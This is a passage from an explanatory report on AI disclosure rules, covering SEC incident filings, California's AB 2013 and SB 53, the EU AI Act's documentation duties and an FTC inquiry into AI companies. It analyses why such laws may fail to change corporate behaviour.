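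The companies didn't necessarily break any rules. They have to report what a reasonable investor would consider important, and an incident can seriously harm a few people without affecting the finances of a company as large as Alphabet. The incidents that did appear in filings tended to involve formal legal action or large losses, such as about $304 million at the property company Zillow and $478 million at Cruise, General Motors' self-driving car business. The SEC has a specific rule for important cybersecurity incidents but had none for AI incidents during the study period. The law therefore often required only general warnings, and companies seldom went further.

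### Three reasons disclosure laws may fail

Shen and colleagues argue that laws on AI training data suffer from three fallacies, or gaps. A "specification gap" means that the required information can't achieve the law's stated aim. An "enforcement gap" means that nobody checks that companies publish the information or that it is true. An "impact gap" means that companies publish accurate information but nobody changes their behaviour because of it.

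The specification gap is the easiest to demonstrate. The researchers worked out the minimum information needed to achieve each aim, and AB 2013 often requires less than that.

| What someone wants to find out | What they would need | Required by AB 2013? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the data include personal information | A statement from the developer | Yes |
| Whether the data include their own name or book | A way to search the data for it | No |
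| Whether the data represent a particular population | A large random sample, or all the data | No |
| Whether the people who labelled the data got fair pay | Details of who they were and what they earned | No |

Other cases fit this pattern. LAION truthfully reported in its datasheet that LAION-5B contained disturbing content, but this didn't help anyone find the abuse images. The SEC's rules are meant to inform investors, so unsurprisingly they don't produce a record of harm to the public. New York's law is different because an impact ratio is a precise figure that two employers would calculate in the same way. The law's main weaknesses are that employers decide for themselves whether it covers them, and that few people can find or understand the results.

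Shen and colleagues draw a lesson about enforcement from American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI documentation. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped this random testing, and between 1998 and 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. AB 2013 could also be weakly enforced. The law doesn't name an agency to enforce it, so California's Attorney General will probably have to do so under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. Private citizens could sue only if the missing disclosure itself had cost them money, which would be hard to prove.

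Enforcement can be simple when the organiser knows who has to comply, as NeurIPS does. Authors must submit their datasets to publish them there, software can check the metadata, and the conference can reject the paper. New York City, by contrast, has no list of employers that use hiring tools. AB 2013 falls between these cases because anyone can see which large companies offer generative AI and whether they have posted a statement, but outsiders can't check the statement against the training data. Even NeurIPS mostly checks that fields are filled in, so its high compliance rate is weak evidence that the metadata is accurate.

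The evidence that disclosure affects consumers' choices is mixed. Shen and colleagues point out that consumers can pressure companies only if they have an alternative, and there may be no large language model that hasn't learned from copyrighted text. People do respond to disclosure when the choice is easy. In Klesel and Messer's experiment, energy grades led many more people to choose the more efficient AI model. Participants saw those grades side by side when they chose, whereas companies publish their AB 2013 statements in different formats on different websites.

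Disclosure rules can also change behaviour in ways that legislators didn't intend. After the United States required food companies to label sesame as an allergen, more products listed it as an ingredient, because declaring sesame is less risky for a company than leaving it out. People with the allergy then had fewer foods to choose from. An AI company can similarly protect itself by stating that its data "may" include copyrighted material, whether or not it has checked.

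### What the European Union requires

Under the EU's AI Act, providers of general-purpose models (the legal term for foundation models) have separate documentation duties, each meant for a different reader.

Under the EU AI Act, providers of general-purpose AI models must keep technical documentation on how they trained and tested a model, and give it to regulators on request. They must also give businesses that build the model into their own products enough information to understand what it can and can't do. The second duty could help downstream users, who now depend on whatever the provider chooses to publish. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from both duties unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

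The general public gets only a summary of the training data. Kochetkov (2026), in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, explains that this summary is the only routine way for authors who have told AI companies not to use their work to check whether the companies complied. He argues that it suits regulators better than authors, because it doesn't identify individual works. None of the 40 laws, court decisions and policy documents he analysed, from the EU, the United States and elsewhere, created a general duty to acknowledge authors whose work was used for training.

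The EU's rules are stronger than California's in two ways. The European Commission published a template for the summary in July 2025, so readers should be able to compare companies. It can also impose much larger fines, up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Shen and colleagues still doubt that the required information is detailed enough to change what companies do.

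The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has had the power to fine providers since 2 August 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to document models that were already on the market, so a missing summary for an older model isn't a violation yet. Researchers who count summaries have to check each model's release date first. They can't assess the other two duties this way, because those documents don't have to be public. They would have to ask downstream businesses whether the information they receive is useful.

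### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers safety rather than training data. It applies to developers of the models that need the most computing power, with the strictest duties for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report summarising their assessment of those risks and the role of outside evaluators in it. They can include this information in a system card or model card, so the law now requires some of what companies used to publish voluntarily.

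Some of the law's details address problems with earlier voluntary cards. A developer that removes sensitive information from a report must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for removing it allow. The report is due by the time the developer makes the model available to others, unless it shares the model mainly for development or evaluation. A company might try to use this exception for a "preview", but that would be harder to justify for a preview that anyone can use, such as Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation.

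The long cards that OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026 are poor evidence that SB 53 works, because both companies were publishing such cards before it took effect. SpaceXAI is a better test because its record is patchier. It released Grok 4.5 without a card six months after the law came into force. That doesn't prove a violation, since the company may have published the required information elsewhere or concluded that the law didn't cover this model. As with New York's employers, an outsider can't identify a breach without knowing whether the law applied. But the missing card suggests that the law hadn't made cards routine for every large developer.

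SB 53 could affect conduct more directly than AB 2013, because it requires developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a framework contains a clear promise, such as testing whether every new model can help with biological weapons before releasing it, the state can check whether the company kept it. But Stelling and colleagues found vague promises in most frameworks, and these would be almost impossible to break, so the law may give companies a reason to keep them vague.

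### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

A company's documents can also create legal risk even without an AI-specific law. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against businesses that deceive consumers, and a false safety claim in a system card might count as deception. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies.

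Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, and it said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and lead it to change how it designs its models. An inquiry isn't a finding that either company did anything wrong.

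The FTC can demand internal records that readers of a system card never see. It could check the accuracy of a company's public account of an incident against what its staff wrote at the time, a check that AB 2013 does not provide for. Companies may respond by publishing less, because a detailed card contains more statements that could turn out to be wrong than a vague one. New York's employers have already shown that a company may withhold a bad result when publishing it could do the company more harm. Laws that require companies to publish specific results make it harder for them to protect themselves by saying less, provided that someone checks whether the results are there.
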